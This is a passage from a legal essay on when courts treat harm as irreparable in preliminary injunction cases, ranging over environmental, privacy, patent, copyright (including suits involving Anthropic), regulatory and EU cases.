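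The plaintiffs in that case, two Alaskan native villages and a native organisation, lost. They had sued to stop oil companies from exploring in the Bering Sea. The Alaska National Interest Lands Conservation Act required officials to evaluate the effect on subsistence hunting and fishing before leasing public land, and the plaintiffs said that the Secretary of the Interior had failed to do so. The Ninth Circuit ordered exploration to stop, reasoning that courts should presume irreparable damage when an agency fails to evaluate an action's effects thoroughly. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption. The trial judge had found that exploration was unlikely to harm the animals and fish that the villagers depended on, so there was no probable injury for an injunction to prevent. ELR's *Amoco Prod. Co. v. Gambell, Village of* (1987), an entry in a law reporter on environmental cases, records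 that the Court also held the statute did not apply to the outer continental shelf. *Gambell* helps environmental plaintiffs argue that money cannot repair the damage, but they must still prove that the damage is likely.

Money is an inadequate remedy for some losses partly because the people who suffer them are so scattered. Sunstein describes existence value, the amount people would pay to preserve a wild place or a species they never expect to see. A federal appeals court has required agencies to consider it when they assess damages to natural resources. An economist can use it to estimate the loss of a remote island's ecosystem, and a polluter can pay that amount. But the payment cannot go to each person who cared about the island, and no sum would bring back a species that lived only there.

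Defendants have replied that a plaintiff can enjoy nature somewhere else. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), the Forest Service wanted to let companies log about 1,600 acres of a Montana forest after a fire, and argued that the Alliance's members could visit the rest of the forest instead. The Ninth Circuit answered that, by this reasoning, nobody could ever suffer irreparable harm from logging as long as some other part of the forest was still standing. That is a good answer to the general argument, but it works less well for a visitor who wants a quiet walk among trees and does not mind which trees, since he can find a substitute much like the buyer of a standard flat can.

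### Harm from deciding without a study

*Gambell* did not settle what courts should do when a plaintiff cannot prove environmental damage because the government never did the study that would have revealed it. Ginsburg raised this problem in her *Winter* dissent. Stephen Breyer had proposed an answer in the 1980s, as a judge on the First Circuit. *Dangerous Waters* (Kendall 2009) traces how he reached it and argues that he was right.

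Breyer's answer rests on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental impact statement before federal action that would significantly affect the environment. Officials may read the statement and still approve a destructive project. In *Massachusetts v. Watt* (1983), the Interior Department was about to auction oil rights in a fishing area off New England, although its estimate of the oil there had fallen by 97 per cent since it wrote its impact statement. The government argued that less oil meant less environmental damage, so failing to update the statement had injured nobody. Breyer upheld the injunction. In his view the Act is meant to make officials notice environmental effects while they are deciding, so when they decide uninformed, the harm it should prevent has already occurred. His conclusion makes sense on the facts, because a risk to fisheries that was worth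 running for the original amount of oil might not be worth running for 3 per cent of it.

In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), Breyer had to reconcile this view with *Gambell*. Maine wanted to build a cargo terminal on Sears Island, 940 acres of uninhabited land. The project required clearing the site, dredging a channel and building a causeway. Sierra Club argued that the project's environmental impact statement did not properly evaluate the effects of using the island or explore less harmful alternatives. The trial judge refused a preliminary injunction because he read *Gambell* as requiring irreparable damage to the environment itself, meaning physical damage that nobody could later repair.

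In the First Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, Breyer rejected both that reading and the label "procedural harm". As Kendall quotes him, the harm is "the added risk to the environment" when officials decide without a proper analysis before them. The risk arises because an approved project gathers support. The agency signs contracts and spends money, other people make plans that depend on the project, and officials who have defended it in public do not want to back down. By then, a study is much less likely to change the decision.

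Suppose an agency has a 30 per cent chance of choosing a less harmful plan if it studies a project before starting work, but only a 5 per cent chance once work is under way. Starting without the study then raises the probability of the more harmful plan from 70 to 95 per cent. A preliminary injunction prevents that increase, which a court cannot reverse by ordering the study a year later. If the agency had only a 2 per cent chance of changing its plan even with the study done first, starting early would add at most 2 percentage points of risk.

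Breyer used the same reasoning to distinguish *Gambell*. The Alaskan statute also restricted what officials could decide, so a court that found a violation could later require a different choice. The National Environmental Policy Act gives courts no such power. It protects the environment only through the chance that officials will change their minds, and that chance may be gone by the end of the case. The argument for an early order therefore seems stronger under the Act, even though it is the weaker statute.

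Breyer did not think that every violation calls for an injunction, since the judge must still weigh the harms on each side. According to ELR's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), the trial court granted a preliminary injunction against the terminal on remand, on 30 May 1989. Breyer had suggested that this result was possible. The agencies later defended a final impact statement, and Sierra Club lost an appeal over the statement's treatment of secondary impacts. According to that later ruling, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, Maine had decided on the port more than ten years before. That persistence fits Breyer's prediction, although officials might also persist because they still think a port is a good idea.

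At the oral argument in *Winter*, Justice Antonin Scalia said that failing to write an impact statement is only a procedural injury, which affects the entire population, and that the Court's cases require some concrete harm. Breyer responded that a big agency is much less likely to back up once it has committed itself to a course, and that an impact statement is meant to prevent this harm. Kendall sides with Breyer and argues that Scalia confused irreparable harm with standing, the separate rule that a plaintiff must have suffered or face a concrete injury of his own to sue. A whale-watcher who shows that sonar would spoil her trips has standing, and the court can then consider the risk from an uninformed decision. This criticism is right, but Scalia's remark also expresses a reasonable worry that if every missing study counts as irreparable harm, the second *Winter* factor adds nothing to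 the first in these cases. Breyer's view can answer this worry only if courts ask how open the particular agency still was to persuasion, and judges have little evidence about that.

Kendall predicted that the Supreme Court would eventually adopt Breyer's view, though perhaps not soon. It has not done so. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of impact statements, which makes it harder to prove the violation that Breyer's argument depends on.

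### Trees with a price and rivers that recover

Many natural things have partial substitutes. Suppose a contractor mistakenly fells a 200-year-old oak. The trunk might fetch $3,000 as timber, and that payment fully compensates an owner who was growing trees for sale. If the oak shaded a house, its owner could spend $10,000 on the largest tree a nursery can move and get some shade at once, and perhaps the old amount in 40 years. That may be good enough for a 30-year-old couple, but their grandmother is unlikely to live that long. And if the owner valued the tree because her great-grandfather is buried under it, neither the timber price nor a new tree will help her much.

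In *Heninger v. Dunn* (1980), a California case, a neighbour had bulldozed a road across the plaintiffs' land, killing or damaging 225 trees. The road improved access, so the land's market value rose from $179,000 to $184,000. The trial judge awarded nothing for the damage, although replacing the trees would have cost more than $200,000. The appeals court held that owners with a personal reason for restoring their land may recover a reasonable cost of doing so, even if its market value has not fallen. But it considered replacing all the trees out of proportion to the land's value, so the Heningers could recover some restoration costs and still be unable to restore the whole wood.

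When money can replace only part of a loss, a judge cannot sensibly classify the whole loss as reparable or irreparable. It is better to subtract what money can replace and ask whether the remainder is important. For the timber grower, nothing remains. For the owner of the shade tree, the remainder is several decades of thinner shade, which *Gambell*'s phrase "of long duration" probably covers. This approach also keeps a judge from assuming that the price of the timber would compensate everyone who loses the tree, any more than the scrap value of the Pusey horn would have compensated the heir.

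Cleaning up a river may not fully restore what was lost. Suppose a factory poisons 10 miles of river and then pays to clean it, and after 15 years the water is clear and trout from upstream have returned. Money may be an acceptable substitute for the 15 seasons anglers lost, and they now have their river again. But if the dead trout belonged to a local strain found nowhere else, that strain is gone, and the new trout only resemble it. The philosopher Robert Elliot argued in *Faking Nature* (1982) that even a perfect reconstruction of a landscape would lack some of the original's value, as a perfect forgery of a painting does, because people value a landscape partly for how it came to exist.

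Elliot's comparison is most convincing where people have levelled a place and built a copy. A river that recovers once the poison stops is more like a damaged painting that a restorer has cleaned, since the valley, water and surviving plants are still the same ones. Whether the difference matters to a court depends again on what the plaintiff had. Clean water fully restores the river for a town that drinks from it, but cannot restore its usefulness to a biologist who had studied it as one of the last undisturbed rivers in the region.

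### Secrets and personal data

Disclosing a secret can be irreversible even if nothing is physically damaged. A trade secret is business information that has value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The Second Circuit wrote in *FMC Corp. v. Taiwan Tainan Giant Industrial Co.* (1984) that "a trade secret once lost is, of course, lost forever." Once a formula is public, competitors who did nothing wrong can use it without owing the owner anything.

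The same court limited that reason in *Faiveley Transport v. Wabtec* (2009), a dispute over brakes for New York subway cars. Wabtec had made the brakes under a licence, and after the licence ended it developed its own version, which Faiveley said used Faiveley's secrets. The Second Circuit overturned a preliminary injunction because nothing suggested that Wabtec would pass the secrets on. A company that uses a secret to win sales has reason to keep it from others, and a court can later award damages for those sales. The irreparable harm is therefore the spread of the secret, while its use by one competitor may be an ordinary loss of profit.

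With personal data, it is harder to separate access from spread, because the wrong person reading it may itself be the injury. Deleting a file removes one copy, but it doesn't remove unrecorded copies, what readers remember, or the conclusions they drew. Nobody can prove that no other copy exists. How much deletion achieves depends on the data. Hardly anyone could memorise a million bank account numbers, so destroying the database may remove nearly all of the danger. But a clerk who looks up his neighbour's psychiatric diagnosis can remember it after seeing it once, even if the file is then deleted.

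In 2025 American judges repeatedly had to decide whether access to records causes irreparable harm by itself. President Trump had created the US DOGE Service that January to make government technology more efficient, and the government gave its staff access to several agencies' records. In the Social Security case discussed in the first section, two unions and an association of retired people sued on behalf of about seven million members. The agency's records include bank details, tax information and medical histories. The plaintiffs argued that letting unauthorised people see this data was unlawful and harmful in itself, even without proof that anyone had misused it.

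The trial judge, Ellen Hollander, agreed and granted an injunction in April 2025. The full Fourth Circuit at first left it in force. Judge Robert King wrote that the access went beyond what the agency allowed "all but the few most experienced and trusted" of its own employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025). The Supreme Court suspended the injunction in June, and the Fourth Circuit vacated it on 10 April 2026.

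Nine of the fifteen judges held that access without misuse is a real injury, sufficient for standing. Judge Toby Heytens compared it to a psychiatrist handing a patient's private journal to the office janitor. The patient is wronged as soon as the janitor reads it, whether or not he tells anybody. But a different group of nine concluded that the plaintiffs had not shown the injury to be irreparable. Only Heytens and two others belonged to both groups. The other six in the second group doubted that there was any concrete injury.

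Heytens's first reason was that the Privacy Act allows damages for intentional or wilful violations, and the plaintiffs had made little effort to explain why damages would not be enough. The second was that a court could order the staff to destroy the data and any work based on it if the plaintiffs won. On the evidence before Hollander, only 11 people, all within the government, had received access. Three trial judges in Washington had refused injunctions in similar cases during 2025, two because damages might be available later and one because a court could order the data destroyed.

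The argument about damages is weak, although the plaintiffs apparently did little to attack it. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the Privacy Act does not provide damages for mental or emotional distress. If a stranger reads a woman's medical file and she loses no money or job as a result, she may be unable to recover damages under the Act, even though it mentions them.

Heytens's point about destroying data is stronger, but the precedent he cited for it supports less than he needed. *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992) concerned tapes that the tax authorities had already obtained. The Supreme Court held that the case could continue because a judge could still order the government to return or destroy its copies, which would be some relief. It acknowledged that nobody could take back what the officials had learned from the tapes. The Court was deciding whether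 an order would provide any relief, whereas under the second *Winter* factor a judge must decide whether later relief would be adequate.

In January 2026, months after the appeal was argued, the government admitted that some of what it had told Hollander was false. DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside company's server for ten days in March 2025. The agency could not determine exactly what data they had put on the server or whether it was still there. Heytens called the admissions alarming but confined his review to the evidence Hollander had when she ruled, and left the plaintiffs free to seek a new order. King, who dissented with five others, would have considered the corrected facts. In any case, he wrote, waiting for a destruction order would let "the proverbial genie out of the bottle".

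King's position on repair seems better once the data has spread beyond a known group of people, because a judge cannot usefully order the destruction of copies that nobody can find. The ruling depended on there being 11 known recipients and on the plaintiffs not making certain arguments, so it does not establish a general rule that access can always be repaired.

Timing makes these cases especially hard for plaintiffs. Heytens emphasised that an injunction can prevent only new or additional harm. Hollander had found the risk of misuse too speculative to count as irreparable harm when the plaintiffs did not yet have evidence of it. If they had waited until the data was public, an order could have restrained further copying, but it could not have made people forget what they already knew.

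## Losses that could be priced but will not be measured or paid

Courts treat an ordinary loss of money as reparable, and the leading case is *Sampson v. Murray* (1974). Jeanne Murray was a probationary employee of the General Services Administration, which told her in 1971 that it would dismiss her. She claimed that the agency had skipped a required procedure, and a trial judge ordered it to keep her in the job while she pursued an administrative appeal. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that she could recover her lost pay if she won, so a temporary loss of income would not usually be irreparable. He was also unpersuaded by her claim of damage to her reputation, on which the trial judge had heard no witnesses.

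Rehnquist added in a footnote that having few savings, or trouble finding other work, would not normally make the harm irreparable, though he left room for extraordinary cases. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that back pay fully compensates the employee. Suppose a clerk who earned $3,000 a month is out of work for 14 months and then collects $42,000 with interest. If his landlord evicted him in the fifth month, the money does not put him where he would have been had he kept his job. Rehnquist worried that such hardships follow most dismissals, so counting them would make injunctions routine in employment cases. That is a reason to limit injunctions, but it doesn't show that back pay repairs the loss.

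*Sampson* also assumes that a court can calculate the sum owed and that somebody will pay it. If either assumption is wrong, plaintiffs who have lost only money, or things with a monetary value, can still show irreparable harm.

### Goodwill, customers and market position

Goodwill is the custom a business can expect because people know and trust it. Judges often accept that damages cannot make up for lost goodwill, because the calculation depends on sales that never took place. *Preliminary Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases* (Jarosz, Contreras and Vigil, 2023) describes the calculation as a comparison between the actual world and a "but-for world" in which the defendant did nothing unlawful. By the time of trial, the plaintiff's accounts show its actual sales, but an expert has to reconstruct the sales it would have made in the but-for world.

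Many of the examples come from patent law, where patent holders ask courts to stop rivals from selling products that use their inventions. In *AstraZeneca v. Apotex* (2010), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld a preliminary injunction against a generic drug. If the generic went on sale and a later judgment removed it, doctors and patients would be confused and prices would already have changed, and the court thought nobody could calculate the resulting damage to AstraZeneca's goodwill. In a 2015 decision in *Apple v. Samsung*, the same court accepted that losing a smartphone customer can also mean losing that person's later purchases of accessories, software and new phones, and the friends they would have persuaded to buy the same brand.

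There is some evidence that such estimates go badly wrong. Jarosz and colleagues cite a McKinsey study of 1,700 analysts' forecasts for drugs launched between 2002 and 2011, in which more than 60 per cent of the forecasts missed by over 40 per cent. A damages expert has an easier job, since she is looking back and has several years of sales figures. But even six years after launch, when the analysts had sales figures too, the forecasts were still off by as much as 45 per cent.

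In *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?*, a lecture first given in 2011, Sidak (2017) doubts that business losses are often impossible to measure. He points out that computing has become cheap, data plentiful and statistical methods much better. Federal courts also require expert testimony on damages to be scientifically reliable, which would make little sense if reliable methods did not exist. And damages need only be a reasonable inference from the evidence, not an exact figure.

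He is surely right about lost profits on an established product. For a new product, however, a court may refuse to award a loss that an economist can estimate. Jarosz and colleagues collect cases in which judges denied new businesses lost profits because the figures were too speculative, and others in which judges awarded them. Suppose an economist puts a young company's loss between $2 million and $20 million, with a best estimate of $9 million. If the trial judge will award only the $2 million that the company can prove with reasonable certainty, the company can expect to go uncompensated for the other $7 million. The useful question before trial is therefore how much of the loss a court would later award.

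A plaintiff has the awkward task of showing that harm is likely but that its amount is too uncertain to price. Courts make this manageable by requiring stronger proof that harm exists than of how large it is. For example, letters from 40 hospitals that have changed suppliers would show that a company is losing customers, but not how long each would have stayed. In *Takeda v. Mylan* (2020), Takeda warned of permanently lower prices and lost market share. The Federal Circuit agreed that such losses can be irreparable but found Takeda's claims too vague and unsupported.

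#### Value destroyed and value transferred

Sidak would prefer to call harm irreparable when it destroys value rather than moving it from one party to another. If an infringer takes $10 million in profits that a patent holder would have earned, a judgment can move the money back. But if the patent holder responds to the lost profits by cancelling research on its next product, no one gains what the patent holder loses. The people who would have bought that product also lose, and they are not parties to the lawsuit. Sidak thinks these lost inventions are probably the most serious irreparable injuries in patent cases, but he admits they are much harder to measure than lost profits.

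His distinction explains why a court might care about an injury to research, but not why that injury is irreparable. A transfer of $10 million is still unrepaired if the money never comes back, and harm to future customers seems to belong under the public interest factor. In *Eli Lilly v. American Cyanamid* (1996), the Federal Circuit also refused to find irreparable harm in a lost research opportunity, because any manufacturer with a research programme could make the same claim.

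Sidak concedes that none of his economic interpretations explains much about when courts grant injunctions. He conjectures that judges may sometimes grant them to avoid awarding large damages. Judges often set patent damages by imagining the licence fee that the two sides would have agreed on. Suppose the patent holder would have refused anything under $8 million, but the infringer could not have paid more than $5 million and still made a profit, so no licence was possible. A judge who is reluctant to award $8 million may find it easier to say that she cannot measure the harm and grant an injunction. Sidak gives no direct evidence that judges think this way, but if they do, some of the harm that courts call immeasurable is harm they could measure but are unwilling to make the infringer pay for.

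### A four-part test for patent cases

Jarosz and colleagues collected 211 published trial court opinions from 2013 to 2020 in patent cases where someone had sought a preliminary injunction. They concluded that judges often fail to distinguish irreparable harm from harm in general. In a dispute between Olaplex and L'Oréal over a method of bleaching hair, for instance, the trial court granted an injunction on evidence of lost money and reputation, without asking whether a later award could make up for either. The article proposes four requirements, all of which a patent holder would have to meet:

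1. The defendant's conduct would unduly disrupt the status quo.
2. Harm is likely and imminent.
3. The alleged infringement would cause that harm.
4. The patent holder is unlikely to receive adequate compensation.

Suppose a small company sells hospitals a pump with a patented valve, and a larger rival starts selling a pump with the same valve. If the rival began last month and has sold only a few, an injunction would keep the market much as it was. If the rival already had a fifth of the market, an injunction would itself disrupt the market, as a Delaware judge reasoned in *Waters v. Agilent* (2019). Next, the company would need evidence that hospitals are about to switch. A long delay in asking for an injunction would count against the company. The Federal Circuit held in 1995 that a 17-month wait showed there was no real urgency.

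Causation depends on why hospitals buy the rival's pump. If they choose it for its price and would have bought it with an ordinary valve, the company has lost those sales to competition rather than infringement. The Federal Circuit developed this requirement in the Apple cases, where only a few of the thousands of features a phone might contain were in dispute. A patented feature must have some real connection with demand for the product, but it need not be the only reason people buy it.

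Only the last step is directly about repair. The judge would ask whether an expert could work out what the company would have sold without the infringement, whether sales would recover once the infringement stopped, and whether anyone could value less tangible losses, such as harm to reputation. She would also ask whether the rival could pay. Jarosz and colleagues reject any general rule that hard-to-measure losses are irreparable, or that they are too vague to count.

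They sensibly insist on causation, which matches the point in *Winter* that the relevant harm is what the order would prevent. The status quo requirement is less convincing. A rival that has quickly taken a fifth of the market may have done damage that is harder to reverse than a new entrant's, yet under the test its success counts against an injunction. Disruption to the rival's business seems better considered in the balance of hardships, where a judge can compare it with the patent holder's loss.

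### Anthropic as defendant and as plaintiff

Two cases about Anthropic, which makes the AI chatbot Claude, show how much depends on the evidence of loss and on who would pay for it. In 2023 a group of music publishers sued the company for training Claude on their song lyrics without permission. They first asked for a preliminary injunction that November and refiled in August 2024, after the case moved from Tennessee to California, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee denies Concord Music’s motion for preliminary injunction on Anthropic’s training* (2025). Anthropic agreed to keep filters that stop Claude from reproducing the lyrics, which left only the training in dispute. Judge Eumi Lee refused the injunction on 25 March 2025, in *Concord v. Anthropic*.

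The publishers said that losing control of the lyrics would damage their reputation and goodwill. In an order quoted in Sookman (2025), *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*, Lee found that their examples mostly concerned Claude's answers, which the agreement already covered. Their written statements called the training "enormously damaging" without explaining how. She added that all copyright infringement involves some loss of control, so accepting the argument on this evidence would entitle every copyright owner to an injunction.

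They also argued that unpaid training would weaken their position in negotiating licences with other AI developers, and that the practice would become entrenched before trial. Lee replied that they had not identified any deal they had lost or had to renegotiate on worse terms. On their own evidence, the market for training licences had grown during the lawsuit. She reasoned that if other developers were paying for licences, any harm to that market would be "compensable", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*.

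Licences make damages easier to calculate, but infringement may lower their price. Suppose a song's licence would sell for $100 if every developer had to pay, but sells for only $40 because a large developer uses the song for free. Damages based on the $40 price would undercompensate the publisher. The publishers had not shown any such fall in prices, so Lee did not need to resolve this problem.

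The judge was also concerned that the proposed order might have covered hundreds of thousands of songs, when the complaint listed only about 500. She wrote that requiring Anthropic to retrain its existing models could impose unforeseeable costs, in a passage quoted in TechTarget's *Anthropic's early lawsuit win pushes courts forward on fair use*. Because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm, she did not decide the remaining *Winter* factors, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*.

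The publishers said they would pursue money instead. In July 2026 they filed an amended complaint seeking up to $150,000 per song, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic*. For 500 songs, the maximum would be $75 million. These are statutory damages, which a court sets within a range fixed by Congress, so the publishers need not prove their actual loss. This largely avoids the problem of measurement, but the award may not match the loss.

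At a hearing on 21 October 2026, Anthropic asked Lee to rule that the training was fair use, meaning copying that needs no permission. She did not rule that day (The Straits Times, *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*). At another hearing on 30 October, she complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue (Atkins, 2026, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). On 4 November, a judge dismissed the publishers' claims in a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

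The Third Circuit appeals court has since found that AI training can harm a market for licences. It ruled on 29 September 2026 in a case about the editorial summaries in a legal database, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The finding is compatible with Lee's ruling because it concerned fair use, which does not depend on whether damages would be adequate.

In March 2026 Anthropic itself sought an injunction. The Department of War had labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic said private customers were hesitating over contracts and that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue. Judge Rita Lin, who sits in the same federal district as Lee, granted a preliminary injunction.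 She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech, and that the government's measures threatened to cripple the business.

Anthropic could have put a price on some of those contracts. But many customers who avoid a company the government has called a security risk will never say why, and federal agencies ordinarily do not pay damages for such lost business. The publishers, by contrast, were seeking royalties from a private company that later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in another case. Lin's ruling rested on commercial harm and also on the loss of free speech, which courts commonly treat as irreparable without proof of lost income.

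The government appealed. Anthropic had also filed a petition in the District of Columbia Circuit, which hears challenges under a separate statute on supply chain risks. In April 2026 that court refused to suspend the designation under that statute while it considered the petition. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but regarded the company's interests as mainly financial and gave more weight to the military's control over its own technology during a conflict.

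### Defendants who cannot pay

A defendant is judgment-proof if he cannot pay the damages a court would award. The plaintiff's loss may then go uncompensated even though a court could calculate it. In *QBAS v. C Walters Intercoastal* (2010), the defendants had failed to pay for earlier purchases of the patented product and had told the court that their finances were precarious. The judge granted a preliminary injunction because winning damages at trial would have gained the plaintiffs little.

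Other courts have required less evidence. In *Peng v. The Partnerships* (2021), an Illinois judge found the harm irreparable because the defendants were believed to live in China, which made a judgment "likely uncollectable". Jarosz and colleagues observe that the court didn't explain its reasoning or the facts behind it. A foreign defendant may be rich and have assets in the United States, so a judge should at least ask what the plaintiff could seize.

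Sidak argues that insolvency does not make harm irreparable, because bankruptcy law already deals with debts that a company cannot pay. The plaintiff becomes a creditor and may end up owning the business that harmed it. He describes a California trade secrets dispute in which a jury awarded a billion dollars and the parties then settled. The owner of the secrets received damages and a stake in the other company, whose chief executive had to leave.

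That outcome was possible because the company was worth owning. Suppose a plaintiff wins a $10 million judgment against a company with assets of $3 million. A bank with a mortgage over those assets takes the first $2 million, and other creditors are owed $5 million. Bankruptcy law divides the remaining $1 million in proportion among claims of $15 million, so the plaintiff receives about $667,000 and most of the loss goes unpaid.

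An injunction can keep an insolvent defendant from causing more harm, but it usually can't keep him from spending the money he has. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), investors sued a Mexican company over unpaid notes and feared that, before they obtained a judgment, it would give its remaining assets to other creditors. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a federal court has no general power to freeze a defendant's unrelated assets only to protect a later award of damages. English courts have issued such freezing orders since the 1970s. The American rule makes it more important to stop the harmful act itself, if the plaintiff can identify one.

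The plaintiff's finances can also matter. In *BlephEx v. Myco* (2020), a small company had sold only 118 of its patented devices before a competitor entered the market, and said it would not survive until trial. The judge granted an injunction. Even a solvent competitor could not have repaired that loss by paying the right amount several years later, because the company might have closed by then.

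### Governments that do not have to pay

Sovereign immunity can leave a loss uncompensated even when the government has the money to pay. Nobody can obtain damages from the United States unless Congress has consented. It has consented to some claims, including refunds of overpaid tax and many claims for breach of contract. Murray could recover lost wages because a back-pay statute covered federal employees. But Congress has not generally agreed to reimburse people for the cost of obeying a regulation that a court later strikes down.

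Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Thunder Basin Coal v. Reich* (1994) that obeying an invalid regulation almost always causes irreparable harm, because nobody can recover the costs. The Fifth Circuit has largely followed him. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), when it ended a federal ban on evictions during the pandemic. It said landlords were losing rent with no guarantee of recovering it. The Second Circuit, however, has said that ordinary compliance costs are typically not enough to show irreparable harm.

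Scalia's position follows from the definition of irreparable harm, but nearly every regulation costs something to obey. If any unrecoverable cost is enough, the second *Winter* factor will rarely stop a business from getting an early order against a federal rule.

Chief Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia took a middle course in July 2026 in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Sonderling*. The Department of Labor had published a rule on 1 June requiring unions with annual receipts above $40 million to report their finances in much greater detail. The rule took effect on 1 July, the day the federation (the AFL-CIO) began its financial year. The AFL-CIO planned to challenge the whole rule later, but for the moment it asked only for a delay until January 2027, arguing that the effective date was arbitrarily soon.

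Because the request was narrow, most of the federation's costs did not count. It would have to buy new accounting software and train its staff whether the rule began in July or in January, so the early date did not cause those expenses. The only relevant cost was that of going back over payments its accountants had entered before the new software was ready. Boasberg accepted that the government's immunity made any such cost unrecoverable, but he refused relief because harm must also be "great", a requirement his appeals court had laid down in *Wisconsin Gas*. An earlier judge had reasoned that without this requirement, an unrecoverable loss of $1 would count as irreparable harm.

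The federation described the work as slow and prone to error but did not estimate its cost. Boasberg wondered whether it was $10, $1,000 or $1 million. He wanted clear evidence that the cost would be large, though not an exact amount. He also doubted that extra accounting work would stop the union's negotiators from doing their jobs.

Timing gave the judge a separate reason to refuse the delay. The accountants would probably not have to redo any entries until the financial year ended in mid-2027, and the parties had agreed to finish their written arguments on the whole case by September 2026. If the federation won, it would probably never have to do the work. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a union with a well-supported estimate of, say, $3 million in immediate costs could get a delay.

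Requiring a great loss prevents courts from blocking national rules over trivial costs, but it works badly when costs are small for each business and large in total. If a rule costs 50,000 shops $400 each, no shop has a great loss, yet together they lose $20 million they cannot recover.

#### Money that the government pays out

The same reasoning can help the government when the government stands to lose money. In February 2025 the Department of Education ended grants for recruiting and training teachers. Eight states sued, and a trial judge temporarily ordered the department to restore the grants in those states. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the order. The Court found that the government was unlikely to recover the money once it was paid, because no grantee had promised to return it and the trial judge had not required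 a bond.

The majority treated the states' loss as reparable. If the states won, they could recover the unpaid grants by suing in an appropriate court, and they had said they could afford to keep the programmes running in the meantime. If they chose to close the programmes instead, the majority reasoned, they would be causing any irreparable harm themselves. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the states had consistently said the loss of the grants was already forcing them to cut back on training.

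The majority's argument about recovery is reasonable for a small charity that spends its grant on salaries and has no reserves. It is weaker for a state university, which will still exist in five years and can repay a debt. Counting the states' loss purely as money also leaves out the trainees, since a grant that arrives two years late can pay for new trainees but will not put a teacher in a classroom this year.

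### The European Union's narrower exception

The courts of the European Union also require serious and irreparable harm before they suspend a measure adopted by an EU institution. They too treat financial loss as reparable in principle. The usual exception is for an applicant that would probably go out of business before the final judgment. A company can also succeed by showing that it would lose a large share of its market and could not win it back. When judges assess whether a company would survive, they may take account of the resources of its corporate group.

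Applicants have argued that they should not have to risk ruin when they are unlikely to recover damages from an EU institution. In *Commission v. Euroalliages* (2001), European producers of ferro-silicon, an alloy used in making steel, had objected when the Commission allowed duties on cheap imports to lapse. A lower court judge found their losses irreparable because the Commission's wide discretion would make it hard to win damages. The President of the Court of Justice disagreed, holding that doubt about winning damages later was not enough by itself to make the losses irreparable.

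American judges apply a similar survival test, but only to recoverable losses. Under *Wisconsin Gas*, such a loss can count as irreparable only if it threatens the existence of the plaintiff's business. Suppose a company worth $1 billion would lose $5 million to a new rule and could never recover it. The company might obtain an injunction in Washington, but it would almost certainly fail to show irreparable harm before the EU's courts in Luxembourg.

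Under the European rule, most businesses cannot get a public measure suspended merely because complying with it is expensive. The rule's weakness is that it may leave a healthy company with a permanent loss and no remedy, while a badly run competitor gets relief because the same cost would bankrupt it.

### The same loss with a different payer

Whether a loss counts as irreparable can therefore depend on facts that have nothing to do with what the victim lost. Suppose a factory has to spend $2 million on a filter that the law did not actually require it to install. In an American court, the result would usually depend on who had made it do so:

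| Who wrongly required the filter | Could the factory recover the $2 million? | Likely view of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A solvent customer, in breach of contract | Yes, as damages | Reparable |
| A customer close to bankruptcy | Only a small part | Possibly irreparable |
| A federal agency, under an invalid rule | No, because of immunity | Irreparable in many courts, if the loss is great |

If the factory had instead overpaid $2 million in federal tax, it could claim a refund, so the loss would be reparable even though the government caused it.

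This makes sense from the factory's side, though it may look arbitrary. The factory gets its money back in some of these cases and ends up $2 million poorer in others, and an early order is meant to prevent lasting losses. The classification is still a poor guide to how bad an act is. A careful regulator that misreads the law can cause irreparable harm, even though a rich company's deliberate breach of contract may not.

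People can also sometimes change whether a loss counts as irreparable without changing the loss itself. A defendant might put $2 million into an account that the court controls, so that the plaintiff is sure to collect if he wins. Congress could agree to refund the cost of obeying invalid rules. In the education case, a binding promise from the grantees to return the money would have answered one of the majority's main reasons for suspending the order. An unsecured promise is worth less if the person making it may be insolvent by the end of the trial, so a judge who relies on it has to predict that person's finances several years ahead.

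## Whether the test decides cases, and when irreparable harm is presumed

Judges have some freedom in classifying a loss. One judge may treat a lost customer as a sum that can be calculated, and another as damage to goodwill that nobody can value. Sceptics suspect that judges often decide first whether they want to grant the injunction, and then describe the harm to match. In some kinds of case, judges do not have to classify the loss because they apply a presumption of irreparable harm, which treats harm as irreparable once the plaintiff shows a certain kind of violation.

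### Laycock's argument that the rule is dead

The best-known sceptic is Douglas Laycock, a specialist in the law of remedies. *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (Laycock 1990), an article he expanded into a book the following year, draws on more than 1,400 cases. He concluded that courts constantly recite the rule against granting an injunction where damages would be adequate, but almost never use it to deny a winning plaintiff the remedy he wants.

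His explanation is that courts generally treat damages as adequate only if the plaintiff could use the money to replace exactly what he lost. Someone who loses a farm, an heirloom or the right to vote cannot do that, so he passes the test easily. A baker who is short of ordinary flour fails it, but he seldom wants a court order, since buying flour elsewhere is quicker than suing. The rule therefore mostly excludes people who would not have asked for an injunction.

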